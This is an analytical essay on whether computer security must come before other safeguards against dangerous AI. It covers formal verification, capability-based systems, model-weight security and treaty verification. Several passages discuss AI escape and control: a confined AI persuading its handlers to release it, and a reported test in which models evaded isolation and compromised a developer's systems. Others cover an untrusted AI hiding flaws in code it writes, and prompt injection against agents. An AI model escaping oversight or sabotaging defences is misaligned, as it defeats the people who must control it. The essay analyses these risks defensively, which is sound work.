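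The paper's solution is "genetic takeover", a term from a 1982 book on the origins of life. A new system starts out inside the old one and works alongside it without competing directly. As it spreads, people move more of their work to it, until the old system becomes obsolete. Personal computers, for example, first complemented mainframes and then replaced many of them. A power company could also first run its old control software inside a secure compartment that limits what the software can reach, then replace the old parts one at a time.

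Building codes offer a precedent. Cities in earthquake zones gradually become safer by requiring owners to reinforce unsafe buildings when they renovate them, rather than by demolishing them all.

Peterson and colleagues write that a security mechanism is very unlikely to spread if it costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative. They estimate that a processor designed so that buyers could check it for tampering would perform at least ten times worse for its cost. Computation on Ethereum, a blockchain network in which many computers repeat and check the same work, is at least 10,000 times more expensive than on such a processor, and so at least 100,000 times as expensive as on an ordinary chip. Such systems make sense only for small tasks in which trust is worth a great deal.

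Most companies also have little reason to pay for secure designs. Attackers prefer big targets, so a small company can neglect security while it looks for customers. By the time it is big enough to attract attackers, it can afford to manage its weaknesses without removing them. The paper describes the world as not yet "hostile enough" to make people adopt secure designs.

Peterson and colleagues saw blockchains as an exception, because thieves attack them constantly and victims have no way to recover their losses. But in 2016, after hackers took about $60 million from the DAO, a program running on Ethereum, the Ethereum community created a new version of the system in which the theft had not happened. The paper calls this "a terrible precedent". Their own example undermines the exception, because it shows that people sometimes rescue insecure software even on blockchains.

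Secure products could take more than two decades to fully replace existing industrial equipment. Suppose equipment lasts 15 years, the upper end of the typical range that NIST gives, and owners replace one-fifteenth of it each year. Suppose also that the secure share of new purchases rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years. Half of the installed equipment would then be secure after 12.5 years, and all of it after 25. If the shift to secure equipment began only when a crisis did, most plants would be exposed throughout the crisis.

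### Necessary, first or sufficient?

If attacks by AGI include cyberattacks, then cybersecurity is necessary, but it doesn't follow that cybersecurity has to come first. Researchers can improve software while they learn to train better-behaved AIs, and they could also use early AIs to repair the software.

Even the claim that cybersecurity is necessary for safety from AGI depends on how that safety is achieved. If every computer could withstand an AGI, it could also withstand a human hacker. But if governments prevented anyone from building AGI, or if no AGI wanted to attack, people would be safe from AGI even though criminals could still break into water plants.

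Peterson and colleagues would probably answer that neither situation could last, because knowledge of how to build AGI will spread. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months supports them, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which governments restrict the chips needed to train such models. Without the claim that this knowledge will spread, though, little follows from the inclusion premise about what people should do.

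The argument for putting cybersecurity first is that industry adopts security measures slowly. Secure versions of industrial protocols, for example, have existed for more than two decades, yet few plants use them. This is a reason to start early, but other safeguards don't have to wait.

Slow adoption is also a problem for the proposed solution, because utilities that won't change their default passwords are even less likely to adopt a new kind of operating system voluntarily. Slow adoption is a stronger reason to start early than to rely on genetic takeover.

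The paper doesn't treat security as sufficient. It lists six ways to make an agent, whether a person or a program, act in the interest of whoever gives it a task: choosing the agent carefully, inspecting how it works, limiting what it may do, explaining the task, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Computer security mainly limits what the agent may do, and an agent can still do harm within those limits. For example, an accountant who can open only the company's accounts can still steal from them.

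A second example comes from the proposed defense against nanotechnological weapons, a network of machines that would detect an attack and respond. Engineers could simulate both the weapons and the defenses years before they could build them. During those years, a country might strike first because it feared that a rival was about to, and even perfectly secure computers would not remove that fear. Peterson and colleagues admit they "see no simple answer to this challenge".

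The abstract's claim that security is a prerequisite also covers only "our proposed approaches", which rely on decentralized monitoring and on AIs that restrain one another. Showing that security must come before other measures, such as banning AGI or improving ventilation to protect people from disease, would require a separate argument that those measures depend on computers.

Peterson and colleagues accept that perfect security may be unattainable. They hope that several imperfect protections can provide adequate security by covering one another's weaknesses. If so, each improvement has some value by itself, and other safeguards can begin to benefit long before the work is complete.

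### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program will always meet a written specification if certain assumptions hold. No attacker, however intelligent, can make a valid proof false, but a more intelligent attacker may be better at finding a situation in which an assumption fails, or a harmful action that the specification does not forbid.

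Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that security proofs rely on assumptions that could be false. Their main example of secure software is seL4, an operating system core whose proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its mathematical model describes. A manufacturer could have built a backdoor into the hardware, and they write that no existing proof about software can defend against this.

The paper gives less attention to the risk from specifications. If engineers prove that a pump obeys only commands from a logged-in operator, an intruder who steals the operator's password can still stop the pump without violating the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification common, and thinks the difficulty will then move to writing the specification. In his view, it will still take expertise to check that the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

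Kleppmann's prediction strengthens the case that people could build secure systems before AGI arrives. An AI that writes proofs can make mistakes without doing much harm, because a small, trusted program rejects invalid proofs and the AI can then try again.

But the same progress gives companies a reason to wait, because they can save money by verifying their software later if proofs become much cheaper every year. Waiting is reasonable for a company that runs a website and can install new software overnight. It is riskier for a plant that has to buy new controllers, because its old controllers will take just as long to wear out even if proofs become cheaper.

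### Could an AI talk its way out?

In 2003, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it, even if it could communicate only by text. Peterson and colleagues could not rule this out, but wrote that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us". They suggested that experiments with weaker AI might help measure the danger.

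*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found in experiments that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people had to give up money, not just change an opinion as in a debate.

Releasing a dangerous AI is a much bigger step than making a donation. A handler would know that the AI might be manipulating them, and could lose their job or endanger many lives by giving in. The experiments therefore don't show that an AI could persuade a handler to release it, but they make it unwise to rely on handlers to resist, because someone who can resist skilled people may not be able to resist a machine.

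An AI might also get many attempts to persuade a handler to release it. If each conversation had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 conversations would be 63%. If two people had to approve the release, and each was persuaded independently with the same probability, the chance would fall to 0.1%. The protection would be weaker in practice, because an argument that convinces one handler may well convince the other.

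The security-first argument starts from the premise that somebody will eventually release an AGI, and it concerns what would limit the AGI then, so it doesn't depend on keeping an AI confined. Persuasion is a bigger problem for the idea that computers proven secure would be enough. People still decide who gets access and which updates to install, and a proof about the computer doesn't cover an operator who has been persuaded to give the wrong command.

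Capability-based security can reduce the harm when an attacker deceives an employee, because the employee can hand over only the permissions they hold. The attacker might then have to deceive several employees to do serious damage. Defenders still need to secure their software, even though the risk of persuasion means they also need other protections.

### How have the forecasts turned out?

The paper predicted that attackers would build flaw-finding software into their attack programs. Such a program would discover unknown flaws while in contact with its target, rather than carry a fixed list of exploits. This would probably happen before AGI.

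That forecast was largely right. The Toronto worm chose a different attack for each machine, although it mostly exploited known kinds of weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way through AISI's Zero Energy network, which had no planted route. The patch-to-exploit system that Google found among real attackers came close to what the paper described, but it relied on published patches to identify the flaws.

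The prediction was less daring than it may seem because, as the paper notes, researchers were already combining machine learning with program analysis to find flaws. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* explains that such tools could arrive before AGI because an AI agent can be useful to an attacker without being better than a person at the task overall, as long as it has an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

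Peterson's prediction was more specific about the date but less accurate. In the interview *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement* (Wiblin, 2017), she predicted that AI would be able to probe software for flaws automatically within about two or three years. Chaliasos (2026) writes in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that AI-assisted bug-finding and exploit development became more than an interesting experiment toward the end of 2025. By that measure, Peterson was about five years too early.

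The paper also predicted that existing software architectures would not survive this kind of attack, but so far they have. Peterson compared patching to repairing a pail that keeps rusting through in new places. Firefox partly fits that comparison, since a better model found many flaws that an earlier one had missed. But people still use Firefox, and attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the updates. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because capable attack software is still new.

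Peterson and colleagues' third prediction was that panic after a major breach would lead people to put even more effort into familiar methods that "do not and cannot work", because an emergency seems like the wrong time to experiment. People did respond to PHP2Shell with familiar methods. Website owners installed patches or went offline, and the PHP Foundation asked for more money for security. Project Glasswing also greatly expanded the search for flaws to patch.

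The paper's forecast of people's behavior was more accurate than its harsh judgment of their methods. Quick patching probably prevented many PHP break-ins, and an ordinary password stopped the attempt on the industrial network in Monterrey. These methods work against some attackers, though not all. PHP2Shell was also a milder test than the paper envisioned, because the feared mass takeover never happened.

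The paper called capability-based upgrades to power grid software "by far the most urgent" of its recommendations. It warned that an attack could leave several states without power, cause damage that takes months or even years to repair, and cost up to $1 trillion. The $1 trillion figure comes from the extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario, in which generators take months to repair but 90% of customers have electricity again after four weeks. The paper therefore made the likely blackout sound longer than its source did.

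Electricity is still a sensible priority, because water, communications and fuel all depend on it. Attacks since 2017 give less support for calling it the top priority "by far". NotPetya did its damage mainly through office computers, and the American attacks of July 2026 mostly hit water systems with default or weak passwords. Changing those passwords would have been faster than rebuilding grid software. In the interview with Wiblin, Peterson called the failure of essential services a catastrophic risk but not an existential one, meaning that humanity would survive it.

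### Later versions of the argument

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expanded their ideas into a book, the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* (2022). In an updated version, Duettmann (2024) writes that "any desirable future will rely on computer security at every level", from hardware to the user interface. This claim is much broader than the one in the 2017 abstract, which concerned only the paper's own proposals. It is also harder to defend, because some people might want a future that relies less on computers. But the claim is still that security is necessary, which is compatible with working on other safeguards at the same time.

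The book keeps the plan for secure systems to grow inside insecure ones and eventually outcompete them. It calls for research and new businesses to make such systems easier to adopt. Duettmann also connects it to the work of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that are more useful for defense than for attack, without giving more power to a central authority. Like Peterson and colleagues, he thinks freedom is easier to preserve when defense is easy. If attackers have the advantage, people may accept a powerful ruler who promises to protect them.

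Buterin treats cybersecurity as one of several defenses, alongside protection against disease, physical attack and misinformation, rather than putting it first. According to Bitcoinist, his reason is that an AI could take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or destroying people's trust in one another. An AI that failed at one of these could try another, so perfectly secure computers alone would not protect people.

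The criticism that Buterin found most compelling, that there may be too little time to build these defenses, also applies to the 2017 paper. People could build all of them in 50 years, but AGI might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, so people may also have to slow down dangerous technology. Peterson and colleagues wanted strategies that would work whether AGI came early or late. A genetic takeover that needs 25 years to reach every plant works only if AGI comes late, unless governments pay for faster replacement or people protect the most important systems first.

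Buterin's first response is legal liability. Among other measures, he suggests making the owners of equipment pay if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would create the financial pressure that Peterson and colleagues found missing, without waiting for attacks to create it. Liability would work best on large companies. A small water utility could never pay for a catastrophe, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one would not deter it any further.

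Vitalik Buterin has since put more emphasis on proofs. In May 2026, he argued that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important cybersecurity tools, according to *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026). MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin* (2026) reports that he proposes concentrating this effort on a secure core of highly trusted systems and warns that a proof can't guarantee properties nobody specified. Protecting a small core is more realistic than replacing all the world's software, and it could be the first stage of a genetic takeover.

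If liability isn't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. A forged signature or a tampered chip would defeat the pause, so even this plan needs some trustworthy computers, though only in data centers and at the bodies that sign. Securing those is a far smaller job than securing every computer in the world.

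## Which other safeguards depend on secure computers, and which do not?

Like Buterin's pause, other safeguards depend on particular computers. If an intruder takes control of those computers, some safeguards fail completely, while others only weaken because people or physical barriers still limit what the intruder can do.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they hold nearly all of its abilities. RAND, an American research organization, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief can use stolen weights without restrictions or monitoring. Running a model is also cheap compared with training it. By RAND's figures, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

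A single theft defeats this safeguard, because nobody can recall the copies. RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | 4 |
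| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Even flawless software would block only some of these attacks. A company also needs guards and vetted staff.

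Hardware that limits outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights without blocking its normal output, because the weights are much larger than the text the model produces. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy them in 27 minutes. If a device limited everything leaving the building to 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take 231 days. The model could still send out about 25,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of users. Some of RAND's experts thought companies could adopt such limits without much inconvenience, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and very disruptive.

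Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to guess. Jeffrey Ladish, head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, put most of them at SL2 or SL3 in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in July 2025 were harsher, comparing many laboratories' security to that of universities or startups.

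The companies' plans are more ambitious, but they stop short of the top level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 company policies that cover weight security. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, the companies plan only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI in their published policies. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

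Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but that it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company might extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. Leading companies can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but there is no public evidence that any could keep out a determined major state.

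In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and describes a data center that companies could build today, with proven technology, to run models they have already trained. The design separates the computers into compartments and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would formally verify the rules that govern exchanges between compartments.

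The drawbacks of this protection are limited connectivity, software that must stay unchanged, and restrictions on who may enter. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is a detailed design and a prototype. A company also has to train the model elsewhere before moving it in. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Its researchers constantly change code and models, so their work is much harder to isolate than a finished model.

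Even perfect protection of the weights would not keep a rival behind forever. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that researchers can reveal some important techniques in a brief conversation. A rival who learns them still has to pay for the training, so protecting the weights still delays that rival.

### Misuse filters and usage limits

An AI company can use a second model, called a classifier, to filter out dangerous requests and answers. It can also limit how much each customer uses the model, and exempt trusted customers from some filters. An intruder who steals a trusted customer's password gets those exemptions until someone notices, and one who changes the filter's settings could remove the protection for everyone.

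Someone who steals the weights can bypass all of these measures. This is presumably why Anthropic lists weight security among its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls.

Filters can also fail without an intruder. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, many without adequate screening. Stronger computer security would not have closed this gap. Staff might have caught it by regularly sending requests that the filters should block and investigating any that got through.

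### Verifying international AI agreements

If governments agreed not to train models above a certain size, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country has, where they are and what they are computing. Sales records and chips that report their location could help inspectors count and locate the chips. To show what it is computing, each chip could keep a signed log of its work, and inspectors could rerun random pieces of that work on their own computers.

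Sampling works well if the logs and the choice of samples are secure. If 1% of the logged work is false and inspectors rerun 300 random pieces, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

But if an intruder learns which pieces the inspectors will choose and corrects them beforehand, the inspectors will find nothing wrong, however many they rerun. This kind of verification would then fail completely and give other countries false confidence.

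The security problem is unusually hard because the most likely attacker is the country under inspection. It owns the building, can take the chips apart in private, and may have some of the world's best hackers. The inspectors' monitoring devices could also leak that country's model weights or military plans, so both sides would have to trust the same equipment.

Inspectors could detect a large undeclared data center without trusting any of its computers. If each chip draws one kilowatt, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, and a site that large needs power lines and cooling equipment that outsiders can see. But these signs wouldn't show whether the data center was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

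A limit on the number of chips needs much less computer security than a limit on what the chips may do. Hacked records would make the count less accurate, but inspectors could still visit and count the chips. However, a limit on chips also restricts harmless uses of AI, so governments may be less willing to accept it.

### DNA orders and emergency communications

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialized companies. To keep dangerous material from the wrong customers, a company can use software that compares each order with a list of sequences from harmful organisms. If the software finds a match, an employee checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order.

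An intruder could steal customers' confidential orders, change the list or forge an approval. Screening would then fail at that company, perhaps without anyone noticing, because a dangerous order would look like any other. If many companies shared one list, tampering with it could affect all of them. The companies could reduce this risk by regularly comparing their copies with a signed original kept offline. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory are harder to secure, because the customer controls the screening computer.

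Hacking a company's order screening would weaken the defense against biological weapons but not eliminate it, since a buyer would still need skill and equipment. A company that doesn't screen its orders leaves the same gap without being hacked. As long as such companies exist, making them screen probably helps more than improving security at those that already do. Once they all screen, an attacker has more reason to hack one, so security becomes more important.

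Emergency communications include emergency call centers, crews' radios and public alerts. An intruder could shut down a call center or send a false alert. The Slammer worm accidentally disrupted an emergency call center, and the attackers in Ukraine flooded a power company's phone lines.

A shutdown weakens emergency communication, but crews can still talk by battery-powered radio and officials can use broadcasts or loudspeakers. False alerts may do more lasting harm, because people who have been fooled might ignore a real warning. The most useful protection is a second way to communicate that shares no network, software or power supply with the first, so that one attack can't disable both.

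### Safeguards that need less computer security

Physical inspection depends mainly on people. An inspector can count chips, check a seal or look inside a laboratory freezer. An intruder who falsifies the inventory can send inspectors to the wrong place, but unannounced visits to randomly chosen sites limit the damage.

Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. A smuggler could alter a customs record, but would still have to get the chips across a border. Poor security where AI models are stored weakens the controls more, because a country without enough chips to train an advanced model may have enough to run a stolen one. The controls would still limit how many copies the country could run.

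Courts deciding liability can hear witnesses and examine paper documents as well as computer records. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said it is often unclear who is responsible when an AI system fails or someone misuses it, and that this gives companies less reason to invest in security. They added that liability had brought real improvements where it existed, through consumer protection, purchasing rules or insurance. An intruder could erase the logs that show what happened, and losing them might help a company avoid liability. A law could give companies a reason to protect their logs by presuming that they are at fault if they can't produce them.

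A vaccine already in storage still works if computers fail, although it may need refrigeration. Producing a new vaccine during an emergency is more vulnerable to cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack, Merck could not fill some of its vaccine orders. A stockpile with a paper distribution plan therefore needs much less cybersecurity than a plan to start production after an outbreak.

Alignment research, the attempt to give AI systems the right goals, also needs little protection. Researchers can test many ideas on open-weight models and publish the results. But companies need much better security when they apply those results to a powerful model, because an intruder could tamper with its training, or steal the finished model and train it to behave badly.

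Weak security could also leave less time for alignment. AI Lab Watch argues that if rivals could immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer couldn't give much priority to safety without falling behind. The argument depends on the thief having enough chips to make good use of the model, which is likely for a major state but not for a small criminal group.

### Does secure software need trustworthy AI first?

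Secure software can also depend on having an AI that people can trust to write it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies, presumably including his own, Anthropic. Anthropic's safety roadmap adds that people increasingly rely on its models for "high-stakes code". If AI also writes operating systems, misuse filters and monitoring software, a model with harmful goals could hide weaknesses in all of them.

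Another argument for putting alignment first is that an advanced AI would be an unusually dangerous intruder, because it would start inside its developer's network and might have helped to write the defenses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face also got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. An AI with no inclination to attack would be safer even behind weak defenses, and it could help people repair the world's software.

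The OpenAI incident shows that security can fail against a capable model, but it doesn't show that alignment is the easier problem, because alignment also failed when the models did something their developers didn't want. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its current models "very low (though not negligible)". This is somewhat reassuring about using them to write code, though Anthropic sells them.

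Alignment also needs security, because researchers judge a model partly from test results and training records, and an attacker or the model itself could falsify these. Anthropic wants comprehensive central records of its critical AI development by January 2027, partly to detect such tampering. It plans to use AI to analyze the records, so it will also have to trust that AI.

A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of the same model might both ignore a weakness on purpose. A company would do better to combine models from different developers with human reviewers, but people can read only a small part of the code AI produces.

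Machine-checked proofs can let people use code from an author they don't trust. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku without trusting the person who solved it. An AI with harmful goals could therefore write a program that people use safely, as long as the proof covers everything they care about.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose engineers require a proof that a pump never fills a water tank above 90%. An AI could write a program that obeys this rule but permanently stops the pump on a certain date. The proof would be valid, but the town would run out of water. The engineers could add a rule that the pump must start whenever the level falls below 30%, but they have to think of each rule themselves. If they ask the AI to write the rules, they have to trust it again, although a short list of rules is easier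 to review than a long program.

Nobody knows how to write the rules for some software. The code that trains an AI model is an important example, because no one can yet state mathematically what it means for the resulting model to have good intentions. An untrustworthy AI that writes this code might pass its own goals on to the next model, and a proof that the code runs without errors would not reveal that it had done so.

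Proofs are more useful for small components with a clear purpose, such as the software that controls what may leave RAND's secure data center. People can start building these components with AI they don't fully trust, so alignment doesn't have to come first for this work. For training code and other software that nobody can fully specify, people still need better alignment, careful human review or both.

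| Safeguard | Dependence on cybersecurity | How much security is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Very high, because one theft is irreversible | SL3 against criminals, SL5 against a determined major state |
| Misuse filters and usage limits | High, and they fail if someone steals the weights | Secure weights, accounts and settings, with regular tests that the filters are on |
| Agreements on what chips may compute | Very high | Logs and samples that even the chips' owner can't falsify |
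| Agreements on the number of chips | Moderate | Reasonably accurate records, backed by visits |
| DNA screening | High at each company, moderate overall | A protected list and approval process, with an offline copy of the list |
| Emergency communications | Moderate | A fallback that shares no equipment with the main system |
| Physical inspection | Low | Records good enough to guide random visits |
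| Export controls | Low for shipments, high for keeping advanced AI from other countries | Reliable customs records, plus secure weights |
| Liability law | Low | Logs that a company can't delete without penalty |
| Vaccines and stockpiles | Low once the doses exist | Backup power and a paper plan for distribution |
| Alignment | Low for research, high for training powerful models | Ordinary security for research, protected weights and training records for powerful models |

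## Can computers be made secure against attackers of any skill?

Engineers can build small programs that are free of whole classes of mistakes, so even the most skilled attacker can't exploit mistakes of those kinds. They can also divide up a computer so that someone who takes over one program gains little else. These methods don't protect against a backdoor in a chip, a stolen password or a deceived employee. AI has made the methods much cheaper since 2025, but many plants won't benefit until they replace their equipment.

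### One file and nothing else

Suppose a clerk at a water utility opens an invoice that arrived by email, and a flaw in the document reader lets the sender take control of it. On an ordinary office computer, a program usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so the reader can open everything the clerk can, even though it needs only the invoice.

Under capability-based security, the reader would start with no rights at all. When the clerk clicks on the invoice, the operating system gives the reader permission to read that file and draw in one window. This greatly limits what an attacker can do with the same flaw:

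| What the attacker tries | Reader has all the clerk's rights | Reader has one file and one window |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Show the clerk false payment details | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Copy customer records | Succeeds | Fails |
| Send data over the internet | Succeeds | Fails |
| Connect to other computers | Succeeds | Fails |

The attacker could still trick the clerk into paying the wrong account, because the reader must be able to display an invoice. But the break-in can't spread beyond the reader to the rest of the network.

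In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a capability as a reference to an object combined with a set of rights to use it. The operating system stores capabilities where programs can't alter them, so a program can't forge one. A hijacked reader program can't open the customer records by name, because it can't refer to a file unless it has been given a capability for it.

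The same approach can contain AI agents, which may obey malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) put each agent and each of its tools in a separate compartment. This cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, from 48% to 7%, and the agents could still do their work. Most attacks failed even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. The attacks that succeeded may have misused rights that the agent needed for its task, as with the false invoice.

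### What seL4 proves

Capabilities protect a computer only if its kernel enforces them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory and decides what each program can access. An attacker who takes over the kernel can ignore every limit.

Testing can't rule out a mistake in the kernel, because there are too many cases to try. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. A proof can cover all the cases at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for every a and b.

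In 2009, researchers completed the first such proof for seL4, a kernel built around capabilities. They described in mathematical logic how the kernel should respond to each request, then proved that the C code can do only what this specification allows. This rules out many common programming errors, including the kind that lets a program write outside its own memory.

They later proved that the specification provides security. Klein and colleagues describe three of these results:

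- A program can never gain more authority than the system's access policy allows.
- It can't change another program's data without permission.
- It can't read another program's data without permission.

On some processors, a further proof covers the machine code that runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates C into machine code.

Verifying seL4 took a great deal of labor for a small program. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to machine code, and that verifying it took about 22 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At 2.5 person-years per 1,000 lines, verifying 100 million lines of code would take 250,000 person-years.

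The proof seems to have worked. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody since 2009 has found the verified code departing from its specification. The foundation promotes seL4, but it also admits that people have found defects in parts the proof doesn't cover, such as the startup code and versions that run on several processor cores. Since all this code comes from the same project, the contrast is good evidence that the proof prevented defects in the verified code.

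The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains what could still go wrong despite the proof. The proof assumes that the hardware is trustworthy, that about 340 lines of assembly are correct on Arm processors, and that about 1,200 lines of startup code have loaded the kernel properly. Devices such as network cards can often write directly to memory, so a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. Engineers therefore have to verify the software that controls such devices, or use special hardware to restrict the devices' memory access.

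Security also depends on how the system is configured. If a developer gives two programs permission to change each other's memory, seL4 will let them, and the proof will still be valid.

### The HACMS trials

DARPA tested this approach on real aircraft in a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2013, it hired professional hackers as a red team to attack an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. Klein and colleagues report that the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyberattacks.

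The helicopter's mission computer, which handled communication and the camera, ran one large program on the Linux operating system. The engineers first ran that program on seL4 inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. This let them divide the program into compartments and rewrite the most important ones, though it added no security by itself. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux and expected it to have flaws. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal verification, did most of the work.

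The red team then spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. For the next test, DARPA gave it access to the camera's compartment, as though an earlier attack had succeeded there. The red team had administrator rights in that compartment, all the code and documentation, and access to all of the helicopter's external communications. It still couldn't reach the rest of the helicopter. In February 2017, the red team tried again during a flight with people on board, and the helicopter kept flying safely.

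This is strong evidence that compartments can contain a break-in, because the attackers started inside and had no secrets left to discover. It is weaker evidence that compartments can contain attackers of any skill, because the red team were people with limited time and an AI model could try many more ideas.

DARPA goes further and writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. Klein and colleagues say more cautiously that they had no formal proof of the whole system's security. Much of the software was unverified, and an attacker in the camera's compartment could still send false data to the mission software, so the mission software had to check that data. Their analysis of a similar small drone also left out radio jamming, which doesn't require a software flaw.

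To protect the small drone, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. Computerworld reports that the project covering the helicopter cost $18 million over four and a half years. The military can justify that expense for an aircraft, but few water utilities could.

### Memory-safe languages and CHERI

Writing software in a different programming language is a less demanding way to remove many flaws. C and C++ let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. If a program reserves room for 16 characters and accepts 100, the other 84 overwrite whatever is stored next. An attacker who chooses those 84 characters carefully may be able to make the computer run their own instructions.

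Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent memory errors. The Rust compiler rejects many programs that could make these errors, and the compiled program checks for most of the others as it runs. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in sections they mark as unsafe, so a program without such sections is better protected.

Bradley and Sastry estimate in *The Great Refactor* that memory flaws cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Google found about 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities when it used Rust in Android, according to the blog post *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*. But Rust doesn't stop programmers from making mistakes such as forgetting to check a password. If a program's memory flaws became 1,000 times rarer and its other flaws stayed the same, its total vulnerabilities would fall by only about 70%.

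CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts similar checks into hardware. C programs find data in memory using addresses called pointers. On a CHERI processor, each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may reach, and the processor blocks any access outside them. In effect, each pointer becomes a small capability. Developers can keep much of their C code and recompile it, which makes CHERI attractive for old programs they don't want to rewrite.

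CHERI mainly targets memory flaws, so Bradley and Sastry's 70% is a rough upper limit on the share of vulnerabilities it could remove from C and C++ code. Its main drawback is that owners need new processors. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues listed CHERI and seL4 among several promising projects that had little funding and that industry had not widely adopted. Arm has since built a prototype CHERI processor, but it doesn't protect the controllers already in plants.

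Rust and CHERI often stop a program when they detect a memory error. On an office computer, that is much better than letting an attacker steal data. It helps less on a pump controller, because an attacker who can crash the controller at will can still interrupt the water supply. Engineers need a way to restart the controller safely or switch to another one.

### How far has AI lowered the cost?

Translating old code into Rust used to take programmers thousands of hours. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) used AI to translate six C programs, with a little help from people. All six translations had no unsafe sections and passed every test that came with the original programs. Each took 28 to 90 hours and cost about $460 to $1,780.

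Passing the tests doesn't prove that a translation behaves like the original in every case. An industrial program may depend on an odd behavior that nobody thought to test. Intel has the same problem in its work for TRACTOR, a DARPA program to translate C into Rust. Its *IDEAS for TRACTOR* explains that no conventional tool can reliably translate every C program into safe Rust, so Intel uses language models and then tests whether the two versions behave the same.

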